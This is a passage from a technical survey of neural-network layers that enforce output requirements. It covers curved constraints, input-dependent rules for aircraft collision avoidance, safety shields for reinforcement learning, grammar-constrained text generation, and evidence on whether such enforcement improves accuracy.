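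ShardNet and DisjunctiveNet have not been tested against each other or against the Disjunctive Refinement Layer. ShardNet looks more practical for thousands of polyhedra, because its projection involves only one of them. DisjunctiveNet is better suited to a few rules when keeping the correction as small as possible is important.

### Curved regions and HardNet++

Many physical requirements are curved. A robot that must stay outside an elliptical obstacle, for example, has to satisfy an inequality with squared coordinates. There is generally no formula for the nearest valid point. Goertzen and colleagues designed HardNet++ for such cases. It replaces each curved boundary with a straight one that matches it near the current point, takes a step towards satisfying the straight version, and repeats:

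next y = y − Jᵀ(J Jᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

Here r(y) lists the amounts by which y violates each requirement, and J contains the slopes of the requirements at y. Without the term εI, the formula is the same as HardNet's. HardNet moves y parallel to the boundaries of requirements that already hold, which can prevent y from ever reaching the permitted region when those boundaries are curved. The damping number ε relaxes this restriction and shortens steps that would go too far for the straight approximation to be reliable. It also lets the formula work when there are more requirements than outputs.

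Suppose a single output must satisfy y² ≤ 1, and its raw value is 2. There, y² and its slope are both 4, so the straight-line approximation puts the boundary at 1.25. With ε = 0.3, the layer moves to 1.26. Further steps give 1.04, 1.003 and 1.0002. Each step moves closer to 1, but all of these values are still slightly too large.

The convergence theorem concerns V, which is half the sum of the squared violations. It has these conditions:

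- The gradient of V must not change too abruptly. A number L limits its rate of change, and ε must be greater than L/2.
- The requirements themselves must not change too steeply as the output changes.
- The gradient of V must not vanish, or become too small relative to V, while a requirement is still violated. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and a number μ measures how strongly it holds.

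If a valid output exists, then after k steps:

V ≤ (1 − 2μc)ᵏ × the starting value of V

Here c is a positive number that depends on ε and on the limits in the first two conditions. If the factor in brackets is 0.9, reducing a total violation of 1 to 0.001 takes at most 132 steps, and each further factor of ten takes about 44 more. The bound never reaches zero, so HardNet++ guarantees satisfaction only to a chosen tolerance. For an inequality, the developer can compensate by enforcing a slightly stricter limit. For example, enforcing y² ≤ 0.99 with a tolerance of 0.01 ensures that y² ≤ 1. Equations leave no room for such a margin.

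The requirements can depend on the input, but the conditions must then hold for every input. These conditions can fail even for simple shapes. For example, at the centre of an elliptical obstacle, the slope of the requirement is zero, so the step is zero and the point stays there.

In the experiment, a network planned ten steps for a wheeled robot that had to avoid such an obstacle. There were 50 outputs, 30 equations describing the robot's motion, and 50 inequalities. HardNet++ ran for 500 steps per plan. The researchers compared it with DC3 and a soft penalty on 100 starting positions, and measured how much more each plan cost than the one found by a conventional solver:

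| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average extra cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest extra cost | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest error in the motion equations | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle requirement | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced plans with by far the lowest objective values and the smallest violations of the inequalities, but unlike DC3, it didn't satisfy the motion equations exactly. The theorem doesn't seem to cover this experiment. The equation for the robot's heading alone makes L greater than 2 near a valid plan, so ε would have to be greater than 1, but the researchers used 0.3. The evidence for small violations is therefore a test on 100 starting positions, and a new position could produce a larger violation. A program can check the violation after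 the last step and continue if it is too large, but without the theorem, more steps aren't guaranteed to help.

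## Which kinds of requirement can an output layer guarantee, and which can it not?

Whether a constraint layer can guarantee a requirement depends mainly on what the requirement refers to. "Never report red and green together" concerns one output, so a program can check it from that output alone. "Give similar applicants similar scores" compares the outputs for different inputs. "Never let the tank overflow" concerns a whole sequence of actions. "Detect every pedestrian" concerns who is actually in the street as well as the output.

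### One output

An output layer can guarantee a requirement on a single output, such as a set of clauses or linear inequalities, if at least one valid output exists and the layer can compute one. If a developer knows one valid output, y₀, the simplest layer always returns y₀, whatever the network computes. A slightly better layer returns the network's raw output if it is valid and y₀ otherwise. Both layers guarantee the requirement, but their outputs would often be inaccurate. Projections, circuits and sequential corrections are ways to find a more accurate replacement than y₀, or to find any valid output when the requirements are complicated.

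Both conditions are also necessary. If no valid output exists, anything the layer returns breaks the requirement. If a layer gives the guarantee, running it on any raw output, such as a row of zeros, computes a valid output.

### Requirements that depend on the input

If the feasible set changes with the input, a stored y₀ may be valid for some inputs but not others, so the layer needs a way to compute a valid output for each input.

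Rules that look reasonable separately can together leave some inputs without a valid output. Suppose the input x and the output y both lie between 0 and 1, and the rules are y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.8. If x is 0.9, no value of y satisfies both. Testing only examples with x below 0.8 would miss the problem, but the solver check that Buleshnyi and colleagues use would find it. They also describe a construction that needs no such check. It divides the input space into separate regions, each with its own requirement on the output. If each requirement has a solution, every input has a valid output.

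An output layer cannot guarantee a requirement if no algorithm can find a valid output for every input, even if a valid output always exists. For example, a layer might be required to take any computer program as input and correctly output "stops" or "runs forever". Every program has a correct answer, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can find it for all programs.

The layer also has to determine which facts hold for the current input. If a distance or speed is given as a number, the layer can compare it directly with a limit. A rule such as "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" requires a detector to find pedestrians in the image, and the guarantee covers only those it detects.

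The first rules that researchers built into neural networks linked inputs to outputs, according to the 2022 survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues. In 1989, a system called KBANN turned such rules into the connections of a network and then trained it, but training often corrupted the rules. A separate layer without trainable weights avoids this problem.

### Self-correcting networks

Collision avoidance is a good test case for input-dependent requirements because the relevant facts are numerical inputs. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, receives the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It recommends one of five manoeuvres: clear of conflict (no change), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The full system is a two-gigabyte table, which is too large for many aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate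 it.

Other researchers wrote ten safety requirements for these networks. Under one of them, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Exact ranges define "directly ahead and approaching", including a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, so the requirement doesn't apply to an aircraft 1,499 feet away.

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, present a layer for requirements of the form "if P holds for the input, then Q holds for the scores". P can be any condition that a program can evaluate. Q combines comparisons between class scores, such as "weak left scores higher than clear of conflict", using "and" and "or". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu requirements have this form, and the tenth limits the value of a single score. For each input, the layer works as follows:

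1. Find the requirements whose input conditions hold, and combine their output conditions.
2. If the scores already satisfy them, return the scores unchanged.
3. Otherwise, list the alternatives that the "or"s allow. Each alternative is a set of comparisons, and one can draw each comparison as an arrow from the higher class to the lower one. The alternative is possible if the arrows don't form a circle.
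4. Choose a possible alternative, preferring those that let the network's top class stay on top.
5. Rank the classes in an order that follows the arrows, and assign the existing scores in that order, highest first.

By definition, the layer abstains if and only if no valid output exists. For example, if one rule puts class A above class B for x ≤ 0.5 and another puts B above A for x ≥ 0.5, the layer abstains at x = 0.5 because no output can satisfy both rules.

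In one of the paper's examples, the other aircraft is distant and much slower, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The network gives the five manoeuvres, in the order listed above, scores of 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500. The layer chooses the alternative "weak right scores lower than clear of conflict" and returns 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. "Weak left" is still the top recommendation. This isn't the smallest correction, though, since just swapping the scores of 100 and 140 would also have satisfied the requirement.

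Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's top class whenever the requirements allow that class to be ranked first. A correct prediction therefore stays correct if the requirements never rule out the correct class.

Of the 45 networks, 36 could break at least one of their requirements without the layer, and none could with it. Accuracy remained 100% on 5,000 random test points per network, compared with about 94% for ART, a training method that penalises possible violations. The original training data aren't public, so the test labels came from the original networks. The 100% therefore means only that the layer never changed the top recommendation on a test point. Correcting some violations does require changing it, but no such violation occurred at the test points.

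The layer took about 0.26 milliseconds per input. In another test, on CIFAR-100 photographs, the five highest-scoring classes had to come from the same group of related classes. An ordinary network broke this requirement on about 98% of images. The layer removed every violation and took less than a millisecond per image.

ACAS Xu can pick an invalid manoeuvre even when the scores in every state are valid. Because its sensors are imprecise, the system considers several possible states, averages each manoeuvre's scores over them, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest average. Suppose two head-on states are equally likely. "Clear of conflict", "strong left" and "strong right" score 9, 10 and 0 in one state, and 9, 0 and 10 in the other. "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score in either state, but its average is 9, while the other two average 5, so the system would pick it even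 though the requirement was meant to exclude it.

The "or" in the requirement causes this, because a different manoeuvre beats "clear of conflict" in each state. A requirement that "strong left" always beat "clear of conflict" would still hold after averaging. To guarantee the final choice, the developer would need to enforce the requirement after the averaging step.

### Requirements that compare two inputs

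Leino and colleagues also used their layer to enforce a form of robustness in a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. For each of 500 stored examples, the network had to give every input close to the example the same answer as the example itself. The original network met 328 of these requirements, and with the layer it met all 500.

The layer can enforce such a requirement because the stored example and its answer are known in advance, so the requirement has the familiar form "if the input is close to example 17, answer 'collision'". Robustness in general is harder to enforce because it relates the answers for any two nearby inputs, and neither answer is known in advance.

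Suppose a lender wants two applicants who differ only in their postcode to get the same decision, and a layer corrects each decision separately:

- If the layer can return both "approve" and "reject", some raw output r leads to "approve" and another, s, leads to "reject".
- Some network produces r for one of the applicants and s for the other.
- With that network, the layer returns different decisions, which breaks the requirement.

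A layer that receives one output at a time can therefore guarantee such a relation for arbitrary networks only if every pair of its possible outputs satisfies it. Here, the layer would always have to return the same decision. If the rule let scores differ by up to 0.1, all the layer's possible scores would have to fit in an interval 0.1 wide. Giving the layer access to the applicant's details doesn't solve the problem, because the layer would still have to fix the decision for both applicants itself, with no influence from the network.

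Changing what the network receives can guarantee some requirements that relate its outputs on different inputs. If a lender removes the postcode from the input, two applicants who differ only in postcode get the same decision because the network receives identical inputs for both. When related inputs form small groups, the developer can also run the network on the whole group. For example, the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues includes the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Minervini and Riedel built this rule into a training loss in 2018, which does not guarantee it. Running the network on both orders of the sentences and averaging the two scores would guarantee the rule, because the average is the same whichever sentence comes first.

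No useful classifier can always give nearby images the same class. A chain of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, so a classifier that met this requirement would give all images the same class. Leino and colleagues mention networks that relax the requirement by abstaining where they can't certify that small changes won't affect the class.

Other architectures restrict the whole network to guarantee relations between its outputs on different inputs. In a Lipschitz network, moving the input by a distance d changes each score by at most K·d, where K is a fixed number. One way to ensure this is to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. If K is 1 and the top score leads the next one by 0.3, no change to the input smaller than 0.15 can change the top class.

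A monotone network guarantees that raising a chosen input, such as income, never lowers the output. The developer can ensure this by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from that input, and only activation functions that never decrease.

These restrictions hold for every setting of the weights that the architecture allows, but the developer can't add them to a finished network. They can also conflict with a constraint layer. Projection onto a convex region preserves a Lipschitz limit on Euclidean distance, but a layer that jumps between separate pieces of an allowed region does not.

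Another idea is to store earlier decisions. The monitor described in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) compares each new decision with all the stored ones and lists those where the inputs are close but the decisions are not. A human expert could then review the conflicts.

A layer with the same memory could try to correct the new decision, but there might be no valid one. Suppose a single number describes each applicant, and applicants within 0.6 of each other count as similar. The lender rejects an applicant at 0 and approves one at 1, which is allowed because they aren't similar. The next applicant, at 0.5, is similar to both, so approval would contradict the first decision and rejection would contradict the second.

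A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs of a system. Standard monitoring techniques can't check hyperproperties because the usual logics describe one run at a time (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018, *Monitoring Hyperproperties*). *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) shows that enforcing them is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another without a known limit, so no algorithm can handle every case. It also gives algorithms for restricted cases, such as when a known number of runs take place in parallel.

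### Sequences of actions

An action can be harmless now and still leave no valid action later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

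Suppose the tank contains 97 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. A layer that checks only the next second would let the controller open the valve, because the level can rise to 99 at most. A second later, the controller may have no valid action, because closing the valve would break the three-second rule and keeping it open could overfill the tank. The controller must therefore not open the valve at any level above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100.

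Alshiekh and colleagues use a shield to enforce such requirements on agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards. The shield needs:

- a memory, here of how long ago the valve last changed
- a model of the environment, here the limits on inflow and outflow
- a winning strategy, which is a way of acting that keeps every requirement satisfied forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model

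To find a winning strategy, a program treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. Each state of the game combines the shield's memory with the state of the model. The program starts with all states that break no requirement. It then removes every state in which the environment could leave the controller with no move to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region, so at least one action is always available.

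For the tank, this game has 602 states. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, small grid worlds, a simulated car and the video game Seaquest. The shielded agents met the requirements even while learning, and in most cases they also learned faster.

The guarantee holds only if the environment fits the model. If the real valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the agent to open it at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102. When constructing the shield, the program counts every state in which the environment contradicts the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

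### When the environment is only partly known

Often nobody knows exactly how an environment responds to an action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try each action many times in a simulator to estimate a range for the probability of each result. They then build a shield that is safe for every probability in these ranges.

The ranges are necessary because never observing a failure doesn't prove that it can't happen. If an action causes no failures in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval of this kind still allows a failure probability of up to about 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.04%. The actual ranges are wider because they must all be correct at the same time with the chosen confidence.

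The shield also keeps a budget for the remaining risk. If the agent may fail with a probability of 5%, and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the shield can allow a risk of 8% in one and 2% in the other. The average of these risks, calculated with the worst-case probabilities in the ranges, must never exceed the current budget.

The method guarantees that the probability of breaking the requirement is no higher than the chosen limit, but this guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, such as 95%. In tests on three kinds of simulated environment, the new shields met the limit, while shields based on a single estimate of each probability often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes and three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the tests are. With too few samples,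 the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

*RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that can work without an explicit model of the environment. The shield learns a backup policy that makes the agent as safe as possible, and it directly estimates how safe each action is. The method guarantees that these estimates converge with enough learning, but not that every early action is safe.

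### Generating text under a grammar

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In grammar-constrained generation, a program blocks every token that would make it impossible to complete the text according to a formal grammar, such as the rules for JSON, a common data format. Like a shield, the program needs a memory, for example to track which brackets are still open. It doesn't need a model of an environment, because only the language model's tokens change the text.

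The text can still be invalid if the system cuts it off at a length limit. To prevent this, the program must account for the limit when it selects the allowed tokens. If ten brackets are open and ten tokens remain, it should allow only closing brackets.

Blocking tokens one at a time gives different probabilities from an SPL, which compares complete answers. Suppose a language model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are. Grammar-constrained generation still starts with A 90% of the time, because A has at least one valid continuation. If the system removed all invalid texts and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, only about 8% of texts would start with A.

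### Error rates and facts about the world

A limit on the failure rate is harder to enforce than a ban on failure, even with a complete model of the environment. When failure is banned, a shield can be both safe and fully permissive, meaning it never interferes with an agent that already meets the requirement. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield can't always be both if failure is allowed with some probability between 0 and 1.

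In their example, the agent is sent at random to one of two places and may fail in at most half of all runs. Each place offers a harmless action and a bad one that leads to failure. An agent that takes the bad action in only one place meets the limit, while an agent that takes it in both always fails. But in each run, the shield observes the agent in only one place. If the shield allows the bad action in both places, it allows the agent that always fails. If it blocks the bad action in one place, it interferes with an acceptable agent that takes the bad action only there. A shield can still be safe, for example by allowing the bad action in only one place, but no safe shield can be fully permissive.

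An output layer is even less able to guarantee an error rate, such as "at most 1% of diagnoses are wrong", because the rate also depends on the correct answers and on which patients will arrive. A network can produce the same raw output for a healthy patient and a sick one. A layer that receives only this output has to give both the same diagnosis, so it misdiagnoses one of them. If only patients like that one arrive, the error rate is 100%.

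A layer can enforce a rate on a batch if the rate doesn't depend on the correct answers. For example, if a system processes 100 cases together, a layer can ensure that it flags exactly ten, because this requirement depends only on the 100 results, treated as one output. The layer still can't guarantee that the ten flagged cases are the right ones.

The requirement "every pedestrian is detected" refers to a fact about the street. A layer could satisfy it by always reporting pedestrians everywhere, but then the car would never move. The useful requirement is to report a pedestrian exactly where there is one. This has the form of an input-dependent requirement, and every scene has a valid output. But to enforce it, the layer would need a test that reliably recognises pedestrians, and a developer who had such a test wouldn't need the network. A layer can, however, guarantee a relation between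 reports, for example that whatever the system labels "pedestrian" it also labels "road user".

The table lists the classes of requirement and what a guarantee needs in each case:

| What the requirement refers to | Example | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| One output | "Stomach" implies "gastrointestinal system" | At least one valid output and a way to compute one |
| One input and its output | No "clear of conflict" when an aircraft approaches head-on | A valid output for every input, a way to compute it, and a reliable reading of the input condition |
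| A small group of related inputs | If one sentence contradicts another, the reverse also holds | Running the network on the whole group and combining the results |
| Any two inputs | Similar applicants get similar scores | An architecture that restricts the whole network |
| A sequence of actions | The tank never overflows | A memory, a correct model of the environment and a winning strategy |
| A text built token by token | The text is valid JSON | A memory of the text so far and enough tokens to finish it |
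| The probability of failure in a partly known environment | The agent fails in at most 5% of runs | Enough samples for a shield, which then holds only with a stated confidence |
| An error rate on future inputs | At most 1% of diagnoses are wrong | Beyond an output layer; representative tests can only estimate it |
| A fact about the world | The system reports a pedestrian exactly where there is one | Beyond an output layer without a reliable test for the fact |

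## Does enforcing requirements make predictions more accurate?

Moving an invalid output into the feasible set can bring it closer to the correct answer or take it further away. The outcome depends largely on the shape of the feasible set and on how the layer chooses the replacement.

### What can be proved

For numerical outputs, there is one case in which the correction never hurts. Suppose the feasible set is convex and contains the true answer t. Let f be the raw output and p its Euclidean projection. Then:

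‖f − t‖² ≥ ‖f − p‖² + ‖p − t‖²

If f is invalid, the first term on the right is positive, so p is strictly closer to the truth than f was.

Because the set is convex, every point on the line from p to t is valid. If the angle at p between the directions to f and t were less than 90 degrees, a small step from p towards t would lead to a valid point closer to f. But p is the valid point closest to f, so the angle is at least 90 degrees. The side opposite that angle, from f to t, is therefore the longest side of the triangle.

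In the haemoglobin example, the raw maximum is 12 and the raw minimum is 14, and projection changes both to 13. If the true maximum is 14 and the true minimum is 13, the squared error falls from 5 to 1.

*Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) proves the same result for approximations of whole functions. It also shows that the error can't fall by more than the distance between the raw approximation and the feasible set. Enforcing the requirements therefore can't improve accuracy much when a network breaks them only slightly.

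The theorem concerns the total Euclidean error, so a single output can still get worse. If the true readings are 12 and 11, the predicted maximum was right before the projection and is off by 1 afterwards. The total absolute error can also grow. Suppose three outputs must add up to at most 0, the truth is (0, 0, 0) and the network predicts (0, 0, 3). Projection gives (−1, −1, 2), which lowers the total squared error from 9 to 6 but raises the total absolute error from 3 to 4.

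The theorem doesn't cover layers that set one value at a time. Suppose a network predicts a minimum of 14 and a maximum of 12, and both true readings are 12. A layer that sets the minimum first keeps it at 14 and raises the maximum to 14, which doubles the squared error from 4 to 8. Projection would reduce the error to 2.

If the feasible set isn't convex, only a weaker bound holds: the corrected error is at most twice the original. The true answer t is valid, so the nearest valid point p is at most as far from the raw output f as t is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from p to t is then at most twice the distance from f to t. For example, if y must be at most 1 or at least 3, a raw output of 1.9 is corrected to 1. When the true answer is 3, this raises the error from 1.1 to 2.

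The same argument works for yes-or-no labels if distance means the number of labels that differ. A solver that repairs a prediction by changing as few labels as possible can at most double the number of wrong labels. Suppose the only valid outputs are 000 and 111, the network predicts 110 and the truth is 000. Two labels are wrong, but 111 is only one change away, so the repair makes all three wrong. If the valid outputs are instead 0000 and 1111, the network predicts 1100 and the truth is 0000, both valid outputs are two changes away. The solver may pick 1111, which increases the number of errors from two to four.

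If a layer leaves valid labellings unchanged, adding it to a finished network never lowers the share of completely correct answers and raises it by at most the violation rate. As with an SPL added after training, the layer can't make a correct answer wrong, and any invalid answer it changes was already wrong. Solver repair, C-HMCNN's maximum layer and CCN+ all leave valid labellings unchanged, as long as the threshold is the one the developer built the layer for.

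All these bounds assume that the true answer satisfies the requirements. In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) also analyse requirements that some true answers violate. They study methods that shift probability towards valid answers at prediction time, and prove that this can lower the expected error if and only if the model violates the requirement more than the true answers do. For example, if 5% of the true answers break a rule and the network gives only 3% of its probability to such answers, enforcing the rule can't lower the expected error.

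### How one wrong label spreads through a hierarchy

The maximum layer can more than double the number of errors because it doesn't choose the nearest valid labelling. Suppose a network wrongly predicts "purine nucleotide binding" but correctly leaves out its ancestors, "nucleotide binding" and "binding". The layer adds both ancestors, so one wrong label becomes three. With ten ancestors, there would be eleven wrong labels. Solver repair would instead remove "purine nucleotide binding", making every label correct.

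The maximum layer does better than solver repair when the network correctly predicts the child but misses both ancestors. It adds the two missing ancestors, while solver repair removes the child because that takes one change instead of two, leaving all three labels wrong. The maximum layer therefore suits networks that predict specific labels more reliably than general ones.

Training through the maximum layer with C-HMCNN's modified loss discourages high scores for false children. If a false child with score s has n false ancestors, all with lower raw scores, the layer copies s to each of them. The loss then contains n + 1 terms of −ln(1 − s), so the gradient that lowers the child's score is n + 1 times as large as it would be without the layer.

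### NeSySy

The most detailed test of these layers by researchers who didn't design them uses NeSySy, a program by Buleshnyi and colleagues that generates both requirements and data. For yes-or-no outputs, each task in the main comparison has ten numerical inputs and 15 labels. The program picks a random labelling, then draws random clauses of three labels each, with some labels negated. It discards any clause that the chosen labelling breaks, so at least one labelling satisfies all the requirements. The density of the requirements is the number of clauses per label, so a density of 2 means 30 clauses.

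The program generates the examples by training a neural network to produce varied outputs that nearly satisfy the clauses. When an output breaks a clause, an exact solver replaces it with the nearest valid labelling. Each task has 5,000 examples, 70% of them for training.

The researchers compared four systems:

- an ordinary network that decides each label separately
- an ordinary network with solver repair at prediction time
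- a network trained through CCN+
- a sequential model, which predicts the labels one after another from an ordinary network's scores and the labels it has already chosen

The sequential model never receives the clauses and has to pick them up from the examples. For each method and task, the researchers tried three network sizes and reported the best result. Accuracy is the share of test examples with all 15 labels right, and the table shows the change in percentage points compared with the ordinary network, with standard errors:

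| Density | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model | Violation rate, ordinary network | Violation rate, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 ± 0.77 | +3.86 ± 0.53 | +7.48 ± 0.77 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +0.02 ± 1.07 | +2.90 ± 0.56 | +6.16 ± 1.40 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
| 4 | −1.58 ± 1.29 | +1.60 ± 0.62 | +3.14 ± 1.21 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

At a density of 1, the sequential model gained 5.54 points.

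The tasks are hardest at a density of about 2. Sparser clauses hardly restrict the outputs, and denser ones leave few outputs to choose from. Among 3,000 generated examples, there were about 75 different labellings at density 2 and only about 15 at density 4.

Solver repair made predictions more accurate at every density in the table. At density 2, its gain of 3.86 points means that it found the correct answer for a little over a third of the ordinary network's invalid outputs. This estimate is rough because the best network size could differ between methods.

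None of the CCN+ results in the table differs clearly from zero. The gain at density 2 and the loss at density 4 are both less than 1.4 standard errors. The loss must come from training through the layer or from chance, because CCN+ never changes a valid labelling, so correcting an ordinary network's outputs couldn't have caused it.

The researchers also varied the number of training examples at density 2:

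| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.82 | +5.29 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +0.02 | +6.14 | +9.40 |
| 4,000 | −0.59 | +2.91 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | −0.89 | +2.40 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | −1.31 | +1.70 | +3.91 |

The gains shrink with more than 400 examples, probably because the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes to correct. CCN+ loses 1.31 points, with a standard error of 0.62, so this is the clearest sign that training through the layer can make predictions worse. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a shortcut that satisfies the clauses without capturing the real pattern.

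The choice of network may also matter. CCN+ gained 1.02 points with 3,500 training examples in the main comparison, but lost 0.59 points with 4,000 in this experiment. The two differ mainly because the main comparison used the best of three larger networks.

### NeSySy with numerical outputs

Buleshnyi and colleagues also tested the Disjunctive Refinement Layer on tasks with ten numerical outputs. The clauses had the same form, but each simple statement required an output to lie in a certain interval, such as 0.2 to 0.6.

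The layer made predictions less accurate than an ordinary network's, and the gap grew as the requirements became denser. At density 2, the reported change in mean absolute error was +0.381, which would be a 38% increase if the change is relative, as the researchers describe it. Solver repair reduced the error at every density, with changes from −0.026 at density 1 to −0.050 at density 4.

Compilation of the Disjunctive Refinement Layer timed out above density 2, probably in part because of the form in which it receives requirements. "Between 0.2 and 0.6" is an "and" of two inequalities, so a clause with three such statements has to become eight clauses before compilation starts. Solver repair worked at every density, and each experiment finished within six hours on a laptop. But these tasks were small, and exact repair can take exponential time in the worst case.

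The numerical tasks also show that a network can predict more accurately while breaking requirements more badly. As density increased, the ordinary network's predictions got closer to the correct values but further from the feasible set.

### Why the designers report larger gains

The designers of C-HMCNN, CCN+ and the Disjunctive Refinement Layer report much better results. Several differences could explain the contrast with NeSySy.

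The gain in accuracy depends partly on how many of the ordinary network's outputs were invalid. On the small Warcraft maps, more than a third of its routes were invalid, which left CASPER a lot of room for improvement. On NeSySy at density 4, only 4.04% of its outputs were invalid, so correcting them could have added at most about four points.

The measures also differ. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer paper tested whether classifiers could learn from the synthetic rows. A synthetic row has no single correct answer, so it only has to be realistic. In NeSySy, every output has a correct value, and changing several numbers to satisfy one clause counts as an error in each.

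Tuning may also matter. For synthetic tables under plain linear inequalities, the gain in usefulness almost disappeared when the variables were ordered randomly. Buleshnyi and colleagues used the columns' default order for the Disjunctive Refinement Layer. For CCN+, they put the labels that appear in the most clauses first, regardless of how well the network predicts them. They also mention that CCN+ has its own loss, but they list only ordinary cross-entropy in their settings, which can push scores in the wrong direction.

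Random clauses also differ from those people write. A rule such as "stomach implies gastrointestinal system" reflects how the labels are related in the world, and a layer built for hierarchies can use that relationship. A random clause of three labels is true of the generated data but doesn't help identify which label the network is more likely to have got wrong.

### Real data without designed requirements

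Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, ran a similar comparison on 11 of the real datasets that Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz had used for CCN(h). They kept the original training settings for the ordinary network and for CCN(h). The table shows the percentage of examples with every label right on five of the datasets:

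| Dataset | Ordinary network | CCN(h) | Sequential model | Violation rate, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 26.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 10.7% |
| Scene | 61.8 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 16.7% |
| Yeast | 18.5 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 10.1% |
| Arts | 20.9 | 22.2 | 36.5 | 0.0% |
| Enron | 12.2 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 0.0% |

CCN(h) also had mixed results on real data. It scored several points higher than the ordinary network on Emotions and Scene, but slightly lower on Yeast, even though one in ten of the ordinary network's answers on Yeast was invalid. As with CCN+, correcting those answers can't explain the lower score.

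The result for Arts shows that the sequential model's advantage doesn't come mainly from obeying the requirements. The ordinary network broke practically none of them there, so obeying them could not have improved accuracy. The sequential model still raised accuracy by more than 15 points, presumably because it learned which labels tend to occur together.

The methods differed noticeably on nine datasets, and the sequential model beat both other systems on eight of them. The exception was Medical, where the rules are simple implications and CCN(h) reached 53.8%. The sequential model has an additional network, but the other systems still didn't match it when the researchers varied the number of layers in the ordinary network. The researchers conclude that the architecture matters more than the number of parameters.

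A model that predicts labels one at a time can also guarantee valid outputs. Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues used a solver to check after each label whether the remaining labels could still satisfy the requirements, and dropped any partial answer that failed. This barely changed accuracy, because the model seldom broke the requirements even without the solver. On Cal500, a music dataset where it broke them in 3.6% of cases, no method got every label right on any example.

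These comparisons share a weakness with the designers' own tests, because the researchers who proposed the sequential model also ran the experiments in which it performed best. They caution that the real datasets are small and often have very simple rules.

### Limits of NeSySy

The way NeSySy creates its data may favour solver repair. Unlike real labels, some of its correct answers were made by repairing a neural network's invalid outputs, and the solver repairs predictions using the same definition of distance. If a trained network reproduces one of those invalid outputs, the solver is likely to turn it into the correct answer.

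The program can also discard invalid examples instead of repairing them. In one test, discarding them made the task much easier, and an ordinary network got 90.7% of examples right, up from 70.8% with repaired data. But the comparison of constraint methods used only repaired data, so it is unclear whether the methods would rank the same if invalid examples were discarded.

Buleshnyi and colleagues did not include soft penalties or circuits such as SPLs in their comparison of layers, which used only requirements that stay the same for every input. They also kept most training settings fixed, which makes the effect of density easier to see but may leave some methods poorly tuned. They acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the patterns they found.

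### Training through the layer or adding it later

When a network predicts labels, adding the layer after training often gives most of the benefit, as it did for CASPER and CCN(h). On gene hierarchies, C-HMCNN gained more when it was trained with the layer in place, but only with the modified loss.

Whether a network is trained with the layer or has it added afterwards matters more when the network has to minimise an objective instead of matching known answers. *Pinet* (2025), a paper on a projection layer for convex requirements, gives an example in which the output y must be at most x. The objective is lowest at y = x + 2, which is forbidden, and the best permitted output is x − 2. A network trained without the requirement learns x + 2, which projection changes to x, a valid output but a worse one than x − 2. A network trained through the layer can learn x − 2, because its loss depends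 on the corrected output.

Sometimes training without the requirement makes no sense. If a larger output always lowers the loss and only the requirement limits the output's size, the raw output grows without end.

The *Pinet* paper also compares both approaches on a set of optimisation problems. After about eight seconds of training, the network trained through the layer found solutions with an average relative gap from the optimum of 0.2%, compared with 2.2% for a network trained with soft penalties and projected only afterwards. Both satisfied the requirements equally well. After 50 seconds, the first network's gap had fallen to 0.07%, while more training didn't help the second.

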